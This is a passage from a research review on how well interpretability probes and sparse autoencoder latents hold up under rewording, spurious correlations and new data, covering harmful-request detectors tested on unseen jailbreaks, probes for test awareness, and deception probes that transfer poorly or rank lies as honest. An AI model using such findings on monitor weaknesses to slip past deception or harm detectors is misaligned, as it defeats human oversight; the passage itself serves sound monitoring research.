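The argument holds only for the topics the probes measured, because the activation could have changed a lot in other directions. The change in latents would then reflect a real change in the network. A more direct test would train a second probe on the latents for the same topics. If that probe also kept working after rewording, the latents would have preserved the topic even though the set of active latents changed.

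### Whether a synonym should change the latents

The test also depends on what counts as the same meaning. Li and colleagues assume that the change in meaning between two texts stays within fixed multiples of the number of changed tokens:

L₁ · (tokens changed) ≤ change in meaning ≤ L₂ · (tokens changed)

Adding "not" to a sentence changes one token but reverses the meaning, so the upper limit can hold only if L₂ is large. With a large L₂, the limit no longer ensures, as intended, that small edits change meaning only a little. The lower limit is a problem for the synonym test in particular. Because L₁ is greater than zero, every edit must change the meaning at least slightly, which rules out perfect synonyms.

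Synonyms usually differ slightly in meaning. "Cheap" and "affordable" can describe the same price, but "cheap" can also suggest poor quality, so a latent for poor quality should respond only to "cheap". Many latents also track properties of the word itself, such as its first letter, and should change whenever the word does. In both Gemma models, the larger dictionary kept a smaller share of its top latents, as expected if larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, although the differences are only two or three percentage points.

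Some of the turnover is therefore correct behaviour, which the overlap ratio cannot separate from error. Researchers could separate the two by checking whether each lost latent's label still applies to the reworded text. If "cheap" is changed to "affordable", losing a "starts with C" latent is correct, but losing a "price" latent is an error. Until someone counts these errors, the result is better used to warn autoencoder users that a list of top latents depends partly on word choice than to estimate how often autoencoders are wrong.

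### Probes that respond to irrelevant properties

Probe scores seem steadier under synonyms. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, replaced neutral words in reviews and biographies with synonyms. A probe's score typically changed by only 1–6% of the gap between texts with and without the concept. This isn't directly comparable with the autoencoder result, because a probe score is a single graded number for a broad concept, and Klein averaged the activations over all tokens, which dilutes the effect of one word.

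Klein used the synonyms as a baseline for a harder test, in which the edit changes a property that should be irrelevant to the concept. Let *T* be 1 if a review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let *N* be 1 if it praises the food and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with the score

T + 0.5N

gives 1 or 1.5 to reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.5 to the rest. It ranks every review correctly and has an AUC of 1, but praise for the food alone raises the "service" score by 0.5. Klein's measure of this sensitivity is

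(average change in score when only N changes) / (average score with T − average score without T)

In the example it is 0.5. A value of 0 means the irrelevant property has no average effect, and 1 means it moves the score as much as the concept does.

Klein tested 70 standard probes in each of four settings, on activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the training data, the irrelevant property matched the concept in 90% of examples. People wrote the edits to the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the others. These are the ranges among probes whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best one's:

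| Concept | Irrelevant property | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative review | Words such as "not" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative review | First person ("I", "my") | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

The best AUC was at least 0.966 in every setting, so none of these probes looked faulty by the usual standard. Yet for Qwen, rewriting what a review said about the food moved the "service" score more than halfway to the opposite class. A higher AUC didn't reliably go with lower sensitivity to such rewrites.

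Kumar and colleagues proved that probes can pick up a correlated attribute. Klein's experiments show how much the training examples matter. Customers use the first person about equally often in positive and negative reviews. When Klein selected training reviews so that the first person correlated with negative sentiment, the probes relied on it more strongly than on negation, which is naturally more common in negative reviews. When the property matched the concept in only half of the examples, the average effect mostly disappeared, except on some restaurant reviews.

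Choosing the probe that does best on examples where the two properties conflict also helped, reducing the service probe's sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 for Qwen. When Klein also considered probes with the irrelevant property's direction removed, sensitivity fell to 0.34, while the AUC fell by only 0.007. But this requires labels for the irrelevant property, so someone has to suspect beforehand that it affects the probe.

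The quality of the edits limits the precision of these numbers. Two language models checked that each edit changed only the intended property, and one of them had written many of the edits. Two other models judged 12–22% of a sample of the accepted negation edits to be wrong, for example because they changed the strength of the opinion. The large effects in the restaurant reviews don't have this weakness, since people wrote those edits, but those effects are based on only 86 accepted pairs.

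### Truth in unfamiliar wording

The wording can also make a concept harder for a probe to detect without introducing a competing concept. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes could separate true from false statements after changes in spelling, word order or language. They used ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families and four datasets of statements or question-answer pairs.

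The changes included one to five typos, stray punctuation, inverted word order like Yoda's in *Star Wars*, and translation into French or Spanish. Haller and colleagues also negated statements, which reverses their truth value. They retrained the truth probe on each altered version, whereas some studies apply an already trained probe to a new data set. A low score therefore meant that the probe could not separate true statements from false ones even after training on examples in the new wording.

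They measured how unfamiliar a text was to the model by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. In the OLMo family, whose training data are public, statements with higher perplexity tended to contain phrases rarer in those data.

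On simple statements, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUC of at least 0.96. The AUC fell as typos, punctuation and unusual word order raised the perplexity. Haller and colleagues summarised each decline as the slope of a line through the AUC values, where a more negative slope means a faster decline:

| Model | Simple statements | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −5.30 |
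| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −1.76 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −1.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | +0.29 |

These slopes are for a nonlinear probe, a small neural network, and are useful only for comparison. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a standardised slope with a single predictor cannot be lower than −1.

A flat slope can mean that a probe is robust or that it had little accuracy to lose. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of one comparison because of the second possibility, which may also explain why Gemma 3 looks robust. Their linear probes on Gemma 3 4B have slopes of 0.00 with an error of 0.00 on all four data sets, which would happen if the probes' accuracy were at chance throughout.

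Translation lowered the AUC of the retrained probes, while negation did not. Translation barely raised perplexity, so unfamiliarity cannot explain every decline. Topics that started with lower perplexity were not consistently more robust either. The declines for the history questions, whose texts are unusually long, were among the steepest.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge itself depends on familiar wording. As evidence, they show that the decline was about as steep for questions the model had answered correctly. They also asked the models directly whether a statement was correct, and these answers generally became less accurate too, which makes it less likely that the decline came from the probes alone.

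However, the model had answered the original questions, not the altered ones, and some edits may remove the information needed to judge a statement. A few typos in a name, for example, can leave even a human reader unsure who is meant. Haller and colleagues also chose the best layer on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, so they would have missed it if true and false statements had become easier to tell apart at another layer. The results are good evidence that truth becomes harder to decode in unusual text, but weaker evidence that the model no longer has the relevant knowledge.

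### Readings that depend on the chosen examples

So far, the text under study changed while its meaning stayed the same or nearly the same. The choice of examples used to label a neuron or build a direction can change the result in the same way. Researchers ran into this problem well before sparse autoencoders became common.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, labelled neurons in BERT's last layer by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most. In questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking out objects such as a document or a business card. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text.

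Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, so a clear pattern was not evidence that a neuron had a special role. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest this happens because each collection of sentences occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, with similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and have something in common, but a different collection has different sentences at that edge.

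Their remedy was to test labels on several collections. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its analysis may avoid the illusion because it uses a mixed collection and studies neurons tied to a particular next word. It concedes that the top examples could still all come from one part of the mixture.

Image researchers had a similar problem with concept activation vectors, which Kim and others introduced in 2018. To find a direction for "striped", they train a linear probe to separate striped images from random ones. They then measure, for example, the share of zebra images for which a small step in this direction would raise the network's "zebra" score. A share near 0.5 means that stripes have no consistent effect. Each run uses different random images, so the direction varies. Wenkmann and Garreau warn in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025)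 that one run could give 0.7 and another 0.5 for the same network and concept.

They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of the direction falls roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples. The share of zebra images can remain unstable even as *N* grows, because the concept's effect on some images is so close to zero that it can switch between positive and negative. Averaging several runs helps reduce this instability.

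A concept's direction still depends on which images represent the concept, even with more random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Ramaswamy and others in which different data sets gave quite different directions for the same concept. Nicolson and others found that the direction also varied with the layer and the concept's position in the image.

### The wording behind a probe's direction

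Directions in language models have the same weakness, and it can reverse a conclusion. Several groups have tried to measure whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. They take the average activation on prompts that announce a test, subtract the average on prompts that describe ordinary use, and check how well the resulting direction separates new examples of each kind. Two studies disagreed about whether the direction separates the two kinds of prompt better or worse as models get larger.

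In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six announcements of a test and six descriptions of ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical tasks. Probe directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of only 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. This comparison covered ten models from four families.

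Noël then applied the published kind of score to four sizes of Qwen2.5. The score is the largest distance between the AUC and 0.5 at any layer. In these three cases, the announcement of the test was the same and only the description of ordinary use changed:

| Ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
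| A model serving an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative, and the range included both published results. A correlation across four models can easily arise by chance, so Noël recomputed the trends on separate halves of the test examples. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, so the differences between wordings were mostly reproducible. Two other model families also showed both positive and negative trends, though most were positive.

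These wordings describe different situations, an agent halfway through a job and a person's private chat, so the directions should differ somewhat. The result is still a problem for the published comparisons, because both wordings are reasonable ways to represent "not a test" and the method doesn't specify which to use. As in Klein's experiments, the direction includes whatever else distinguishes the two groups of prompts.

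The examples used for scoring have a similar flaw. The "test" examples are multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests, so a classifier that only counts words separates them with an AUC of 0.993. When Noël scrambled the labels behind one published set of directions, the new directions still reached 70–116% of the published scores.

To estimate how many wordings a fair comparison would need, Noël used a standard formula for the reliability of a measurement:

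reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_wording/k + V_item/n + V_rest/(kn))

V_model is the variance due to real differences between models. V_wording and V_item measure how far those differences depend on the wording and on the test examples, and V_rest is the remaining variance. *k* is the number of wording pairs, and *n* is the number of blocks of examples. Only 0.8% of the variance in the Qwen2.5 scores came from the model itself, and the reliability with one wording was 0.018. Unlimited test examples would raise reliability only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541, still below the usual standard of 0.8.

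If the models differed as much as the published scores imply, about nine wording pairs would be enough. The variances measured on OLMo 2, another model family, give an estimate of ten. Both numbers are uncertain because each estimate comes from only four models. Still, the published studies each used just one wording pair.

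## Sparse autoencoder probes on new data

A probe that works on reworded text may still fail on text that differs in kind from its training data, such as text in another language or a new jailbreak. Researchers call this kind of text out of distribution. A detector for harmful requests has to work on such data because attackers keep changing their prompts.

Some researchers expected sparse autoencoder probes to work better on new data than ordinary probes. In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why by dividing the patterns a probe can learn into three kinds. Noise holds only for the particular training examples, spurious correlations hold throughout the source of those examples but not elsewhere, and true signal also holds on new data. More training examples remove the noise but not the spurious correlations. An ordinary probe, which they call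 dense, uses the whole activation, so it can add up many faint accidental patterns. A probe on a few latents can combine fewer of them. If those latents stand for real concepts, such as "weapons" or "violence", the probe should avoid most accidental patterns and still work on new data.

The weak point in this argument is that an accidental pattern can have its own latent. Suppose only the harmless training prompts include questions. A latent for question marks then helps predict the label, so a method that selects predictive latents may choose it. Sparsity limits how many patterns a probe uses but doesn't ensure that they are the right ones.

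### A comparison on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 data sets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text. The questions range from easy ones, such as whether the text contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a newspaper printed a headline on its front page. Most experiments used published JumpReLU autoencoders, with about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents, on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The researchers repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with a top-k autoencoder.

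To build an autoencoder probe, they recorded the latents at the last token of each training text and calculated for each latent *i*

gapᵢ = |average of zᵢ on texts with the concept − average of zᵢ on texts without it|

They kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest gaps and fitted a logistic regression to them. Probes generally did better with more latents and with autoencoders that had a higher L0. Dictionary size made little difference.

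The autoencoder probes competed with five methods that used the activations directly:

- logistic regression, the standard probe
- logistic regression on only the directions along which the activations vary most
- nearest neighbours, which gives a text the label of the training texts most similar to it
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know whether someone who already had these five methods would gain anything from a sixth. For each task, they chose the method with the best AUC on validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of the fit, and measured its AUC on separate test data. They did this with and without the autoencoder probes among the options:

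gain = test AUC of the method chosen with autoencoder probes − test AUC of the method chosen without them

If one of the original five still wins on the validation data, the gain is exactly zero.

Choosing on validation data matters because picking the best test score can produce an apparent gain by chance. Suppose an autoencoder probe and a baseline are equally good, and luck moves each one's test score up or down by 0.02. In three cases out of four at least one score moves up, so the higher of the two is on average 0.01 above the true value, and the autoencoder seems to have helped when it has added nothing. This briefly misled the researchers. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, their blog post, describes early wins on very noisy data sets that came from taking the best test score. When they chose by validation score, they could not reliably tell which method would do better.

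### Ordinary and difficult training data

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Scores in the other 99 tasks didn't change, so the fall comes entirely from those 14, where the autoencoder probe scored best on the validation data but on average did worse on the test data than the probe it replaced. The average shows that adding autoencoder probes didn't help, but not how far they fall behind when used alone.

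Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this result, since a dense probe already works well with plenty of clean data. They then made the training data worse in three ways. They cut the number of examples to as few as two, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. The autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of difficulty on either model.

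The procedure chose autoencoder probes more often when examples were very scarce, largely because the researchers broke ties in their favour. Ties were common because many methods score perfectly on validation with only a handful of examples. For flipped labels, the researchers compared one autoencoder probe with logistic regression, since faulty validation labels make it unreliable to select a method by validation score. The autoencoder probe did better on individual data sets but not on average. Smith and colleagues nevertheless say the study found an advantage for autoencoders when labels are highly corrupted. They may have been thinking of the early wins.

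The researchers used layer 20 of Gemma because the baselines did best there, which gave the baselines an advantage. A dense probe can combine many weak signals at almost any layer, but a probe with 16 latents needs a layer where a few latents capture the concept. Choosing the best layer for each method would have been fairer, though nobody has shown that it would reverse the result.

Newer autoencoder designs didn't clearly help either. Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B to compare eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka. The later ones made slightly better probes, but the differences between designs were not statistically significant.

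### Eight shifted data sets

For eight of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the ordinary data and tested them on 300 examples of a different kind. Three tasks were to detect whether a historical figure was male, American or a politician, and for these they altered the form of the names or substituted cartoon characters. Three others were to detect whether a text contained "living room", "social security" or "control group", and for these they changed the language of the text. For the last two, on grammar and logical entailment between sentences, they used deliberately extreme examples from an existing collection. For each task, they compared logistic regression with one autoencoder probe, built from a dictionary of 131,000 latents.

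Logistic regression did better overall than the autoencoder probes, which did poorly on the politician, "living room" and entailment tasks. The researchers tested whether the probes did poorly on these three tasks because they relied on spurious latents. They took the eight latents with the largest gaps in each task and had one language model describe them. A second model, o1, ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. The researchers also gave o1 information about how the test data would differ, which a real user often wouldn't have. They then removed the lowest-ranked latents step by step.

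Cutting the probe from eight latents to one raised the AUC on the shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for entailment. For the politician task, the main text says the AUC "increases by 0.077 after pruning". This is probably a mistake for "decreases", because the next sentence says the task needs all eight latents, and an appendix lists it as the one where pruning failed.

The gains are small compared with the losses. For "living room", the best-ranked latent alone scores 0.640 on French text, so the probe with eight latents must have scored about 0.616. That latent scores almost 1 on the original English text, so removing the supposedly spurious latents recovered 0.024 of a drop of nearly 0.4.

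These are the eight latents for "living room", in o1's order:

| Description, shortened | AUC, English | AUC, French |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Indoor settings and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Rooms and enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Places within a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Attractions and travel | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Numbers and dates | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Computing and engineering terms | 0.92 | 0.45 |
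| Laboratory equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The latent that o1 ranked last has the highest score on French text. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that its description is wrong or that the French test set has an accidental pattern of its own. The correlation between o1's ranking and the ranking by French AUC is only 0.17 across all eight latents, but 0.75 without the one o1 ranked last. A reader could not have used the descriptions to pick out the latents that would work on French text.

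The researchers' other explanation was that even the relevant latents are too narrow. They translated "living room" into 15 languages and found that the top latent was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. Its label, "mentions of living rooms or parlors", describes the English texts correctly but is too broad, since the latent misses the French phrase. This is direct evidence for only one latent in one task, and the researchers did not repeat the tests on shifted data with Llama.

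### Harmful requests with unseen jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues studied a more practical task, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on layer 20 activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using harmful prompts from one public collection and harmless prompts from another. They then tested the probes on data from different collections.

The researchers also disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks, using four in training and two others in the new data. They made harmless prompts look dangerous by putting alarming text inside an innocent instruction, such as to count the words in the text (in training) or to repeat it in capitals (in the new data). A probe that only reacted to the word "bomb" would get these prompts wrong. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 new ones.

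The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the new data. The best single latents did much worse and could not even fit the training data, though one came close to the dense probe in some settings after the researchers trained the autoencoder further. Probes on about five or more latents largely closed the gap, and those on about 20 classified new examples from the training sources almost perfectly. On the new data, however, the multi-latent probes still did distinctly worse than the dense probe. The researchers had predicted that autoencoder probes would do worse than the dense probe in distribution but better out of distribution.

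One possible cause was the autoencoder's training data. The published autoencoders for this model were trained on ordinary web text formatted as user prompts, not on real chat responses. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* had already raised doubts that one autoencoder, trained once, could serve every purpose. Smith and colleagues therefore trained some autoencoders from scratch on chat data and gave others further training on it. Both methods helped about equally, but closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Adding the probes' training prompts to the autoencoder's training data made no significant difference.

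They also trained dense probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions in place of the original activations. Such a probe can use every latent at once, so any loss comes from the autoencoder and not from the choice of a few latents. The loss in score was as follows:

| Autoencoder | Training data | Test data from the same sources | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

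Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that autoencoders discard information relevant to harmful intent. That is likely, but the reconstructions might still contain the information needed to classify the new data, and the probe might have learned a direction from the training data that doesn't work on the new data. Training a second probe on reconstructions of the new data would distinguish the two cases.

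The comparison put autoencoders at a disadvantage in two other ways. The dense probe scored above 0.999, so no other method could have beaten it by a noticeable margin. The researchers had also used autoencoder latents to clean the data. One of the most predictive latents in an early version responded to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the dense probe would presumably have learned these differences too and done worse on new data.

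After this project, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and turned to other subjects, including comparing models and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. Other groups had found that autoencoders also did worse than simpler methods at steering models and removing knowledge from them, and the team would not have made the decision on the probing results alone. Smith and colleagues still expect the method to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, but they no longer expect it to transform interpretability, and they suspect that the field has invested too much in it.

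### Results in favour of autoencoder probes

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken and others at Anthropic studied probes for questions about biological weapons and found that autoencoder probes slightly outperformed dense ones. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues reported in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) that autoencoder probes could also carry over well to other languages in some settings. But a mismatch in format between the autoencoder's data and the probe's data could lower the probe's accuracy.

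Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that part of this advantage came from a weak baseline. The Anthropic probes took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread over many tokens. The dense baseline did the same with each number in the activation, which works badly because single numbers usually have no meaning of their own. Suppose a concept's strength is the first number minus the second. A token with the activation (5, 1) has a strength of 4, and one with (1, 5) has a strength of −4. Taking the highest value of each number gives (5, 5), which has a strength of 0, so the result no longer shows that the concept was strong on the first token.

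They built a better baseline that learns which tokens to attend to:

score = Σₜ wₜ (aₜ · v), with wₜ = exp(aₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(aₛ · q)

Here *aₜ* is the activation at token *t*, and *v* is the direction used to read the concept. A second learned direction, *q*, sets each token's weight *wₜ*, and the weights add up to 1. Autoencoder probes that read only the last token had won on 2.2% of data sets. Taking the highest values across tokens raised this to 19.6%, but adding the new baseline to the comparison lowered it to 8.7%. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, although the paper describes a sample of 60 data sets. If the total was 46, the final drop was only five wins. The Anthropic study used a single data set, which could also have been one of the few that suit autoencoders.

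Heindrich and colleagues chose a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They looked for single latents that predicted this in SQuAD, a standard set of passages with questions, using a chat version of Gemma 2 and dictionaries of 131,000 latents. They then applied the best latents to four other data sets. On SQuAD, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and the dense probes about 90%. These are the results on the other data at layer 31:

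| New data | Best latents from SQuAD | Dense probe |
|---|---|---|
| Similar passages and questions (IDK) | A few matched the dense probe | Good |
| Equations, some with an unknown variable | Several did well | Good |
| The age of a celebrity or of an unknown person | A few did well | Poor |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | Poor | Variable |

An autoencoder latent generalized to the celebrity questions when the dense probe didn't. But only some of the top latents did this, and the SQuAD data gave no reliable way to identify them. Combining several latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but did no better on new data than the best single latent. At layer 20, some latents did work well for BoolQ, equations and celebrities, but the search on SQuAD didn't find them. Training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD made most results considerably worse.

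Heindrich and colleagues conclude that good latents can exist even where the standard search misses them. This is plausible, but they identified those latents using the new data. Korznikov and colleagues showed, in tests with random directions, that a large dictionary easily contains a match for almost any label. Evidence that an "answerable" latent is real would have to include success on another data set that wasn't used to choose it.

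Other favourable reports are narrower. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) claims competitive, not superior, performance on out-of-distribution images. Kantamneni and colleagues describe work by Gallifant and others in which autoencoder probes outperformed rival probes on data sets relevant to safety. The autoencoder probes used every latent, pooled over many tokens, and converted each value to 0 or 1, while the rival probes read only one token. When Kantamneni and colleagues converted values to 0 or 1 in their own pooled probes, the results got worse. They also cite a coding task in which switching off latents was more effective than the alternatives at preventing a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Smith and colleagues consider this case somewhat contrived, because an autoencoder can easily give so simple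 a concept its own latent.

### What the failures mean for the method

One response is that autoencoders are for discovering unknown concepts, so a contest at detecting known ones doesn't test what they are for. The discovery of the question marks fits this view, and Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. In a data set meant to separate human from AI-generated text, one of the most predictive latents responded to full stops. The AI texts usually ended in a full stop, while the human ones often ended in a space.

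Another latent exposed faulty labels in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. It was active on "An example of these substances be tobacco", which CoLA labels as grammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample. On the sentences with disputed labels, the latent matched the majority vote more often than a dense probe did. The two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the rest.

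However, simpler methods found the same faults. Logistic regression also picked out the sentence about tobacco. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran their dense probe for AI-generated text over millions of tokens of ordinary text, its highest scores were on punctuation. Autoencoders still have practical advantages. Published dictionaries come with searchable descriptions, and autoencoders separate several patterns that a dense probe mixes into one score. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks from dense probes alone. But these discoveries are about data sets, and they give little support to the larger hope of discovering unknown concepts that a network uses.

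Kantamneni and colleagues and Smith and colleagues both argue for judging sparse autoencoders by their usefulness. Nobody has a list of a network's true features to check a dictionary against, so a fair substitute is to test autoencoders against strong competing methods on a task people care about. Smith and colleagues reason that if autoencoders will one day help detect deception, they should already make something possible that was not possible before. This standard is useful because autoencoders can fail it. Reconstruction error improved with each new design, but probing performance hardly changed.

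A failure on one task is hard to interpret. A concept such as harmful intent may depend a little on each of hundreds of the network's features. A dense probe can add them all up, while a probe on 20 latents cannot, even if every latent matches a true feature exactly. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, and Smith and colleagues say they are no longer sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a dense probe. They also list other possible causes, and suspect a mixture. The latents may be unclean versions of the right concepts, some concepts may be missing from the dictionary, or spurious patterns may have latents as good as those for the true signal. The loss on reconstructed activations suggests that some concepts are missing, and the question marks show that spurious latents are a real danger.

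A third interpretation, which follows Joshi and colleagues, is that the failure is an identification problem, because many dictionaries and choices of latents fit the training data equally well but only some carry over to new data. If so, it would help to have data in which the concept varies separately from the features that usually accompany it, while a larger dictionary or lower reconstruction error would not help by itself. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also reject a return to linear probes and would instead improve how autoencoders learn their directions.

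The identification reading covers two different faults, which need different remedies. In the answerability study, suitable latents seem to have been in the dictionary, but the search selected others. In the "living room" task, the chosen latent responded to the right subject, but only in English, which suggests a fault in the dictionary. However, Kantamneni and colleagues tested only eight of the dictionary's 131,000 latents on French text, so another might respond to living rooms in any language. Searching the whole dictionary with labelled French examples could settle this, provided the researchers confirmed any match on a second set of French texts.

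## Probes for truth, deception and harm on new data

Ordinary probes mostly did better than sparse autoencoder probes on new data, but sparse autoencoder probes are a low standard. Smith and colleagues' dense probe kept an AUC above 0.999 on new harmful requests, while other probes for harm, truth and deception have fallen to chance or below. Researchers usually measure such failures with a transfer table.

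### How to read a transfer table

To make a transfer table, researchers train one probe on each of several data sets and test every probe on all of them. Each row is a training set and each column is a test set. On the diagonal, the training and test examples come from the same source. The other cells show how well a probe transfers.

Kumar (2026; not the lead author of the 2022 work on concept removal) reports AUCs for Gemma 3 27B on three data sets in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*. In the first, the model answered factual questions after being told to be honest or to lie. The second uses role-play. In the third, the deceptive answers contradict what the model seems to believe.

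| Trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three probes look perfect on the diagonal, but only one of the six other cells is well above 0.5. Transfer can also work in only one direction. The role-play probe does fairly well on the questions, but the question probe fails on role-play.

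An AUC of 0.15 means that a random deceptive example gets a higher score than a random honest one only 15% of the time. The probe still separates the two groups, but ranks them in the wrong order, so multiplying its weights by −1 would raise the AUC to 0.85. Reversing a probe with an AUC of 0.50 wouldn't improve it. Nobody can know that a probe needs reversing without labelled examples of the new data, and until it is reversed, it would tend to flag honest answers and pass deceptive ones. Averaging the cells hides the problem, because AUCs of 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.5.

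Poor transfer has two main explanations. The network may have no direction common to all kinds of deception, in which case no training data could help a linear probe find one. Or such a direction may exist, but a probe trained on a single data set picks up something else that predicts the labels there. A failed transfer fits both explanations, so researchers need other evidence to choose between them.

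### Truth

In 2023, several groups reported that language models encode truth along a linear direction and that probes for it worked across various topics, as Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Others soon found exceptions. For example, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones.

This can happen even if the network has a general truth direction. Affirmative statements tend to be true when their words are associated, as "Paris" and "France" are. A probe trained only on such statements can rely on that association, like the confounded probe in the earlier two-number example. It would then rate "Paris is not in France" as true and "Paris is not in Spain" as false. Training on both affirmative and negated statements would remove the shortcut. In 2024, Bürger and others similarly traced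 the negation failures to a truth representation with two dimensions instead of one.

Ying and colleagues tested transfer more widely on Llama-3.3-70B, a large chat model. They used five types of true and false statement: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. They also built two sets of lies:

- **Sycophantic lying.** The model first answered a science question on its own. It then saw the question again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer, and the example counted as a lie if the model switched to agree. In the honest examples, the expert preferred the model's original answer.
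- **Expectation-inverted lying.** The prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user therefore expected falsehoods, so a true statement counted as a lie.

Every probe had an AUC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on one of the five types of statement worked well on the other four but scored only about 0.55 on the two sets of lies. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements.

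The score of 0.28 is partly a result of the labels. In the expectation-inverted data, true statements count as lies, so a probe that learned to detect literal truth from these labels would rank ordinary statements backwards, with an AUC of 0. The actual score suggests that the probe partly detected literal truth, along with something specific to the prompt. The good transfer among the five types may also overstate how well the probes generalize, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote four of the types from similar instructions.

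Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. They conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on a single domain fails to find them.

They also question an argument that models have several separate notions of truth. Earlier studies based this argument on finding that truth directions from different tasks were nearly perpendicular. Most of the 8,192 dimensions in these activations barely vary, and the probes' weights there are largely noise, so two probes can have a cosine similarity near zero and still give similar scores. For example, the probe trained on definitions had an AUC of 0.99 on facts about the world, although the two domains' directions had low cosine similarity.

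Ying and colleagues instead use a similarity that gives more weight to the dimensions that vary:

similarity = (w_A · Σ w_B) / √((w_A · Σ w_A)(w_B · Σ w_B))

Here *w_A* and *w_B* are the two probes' directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for cosine similarity. The close fit is partly to be expected, because the formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If *w_B* classifies those data almost perfectly and *w_A* gives similar scores, *w_A* must do well too. Computing the similarity also requires a probe trained on the new domain, so it can't be used to predict how a probe will do on unlabelled data.

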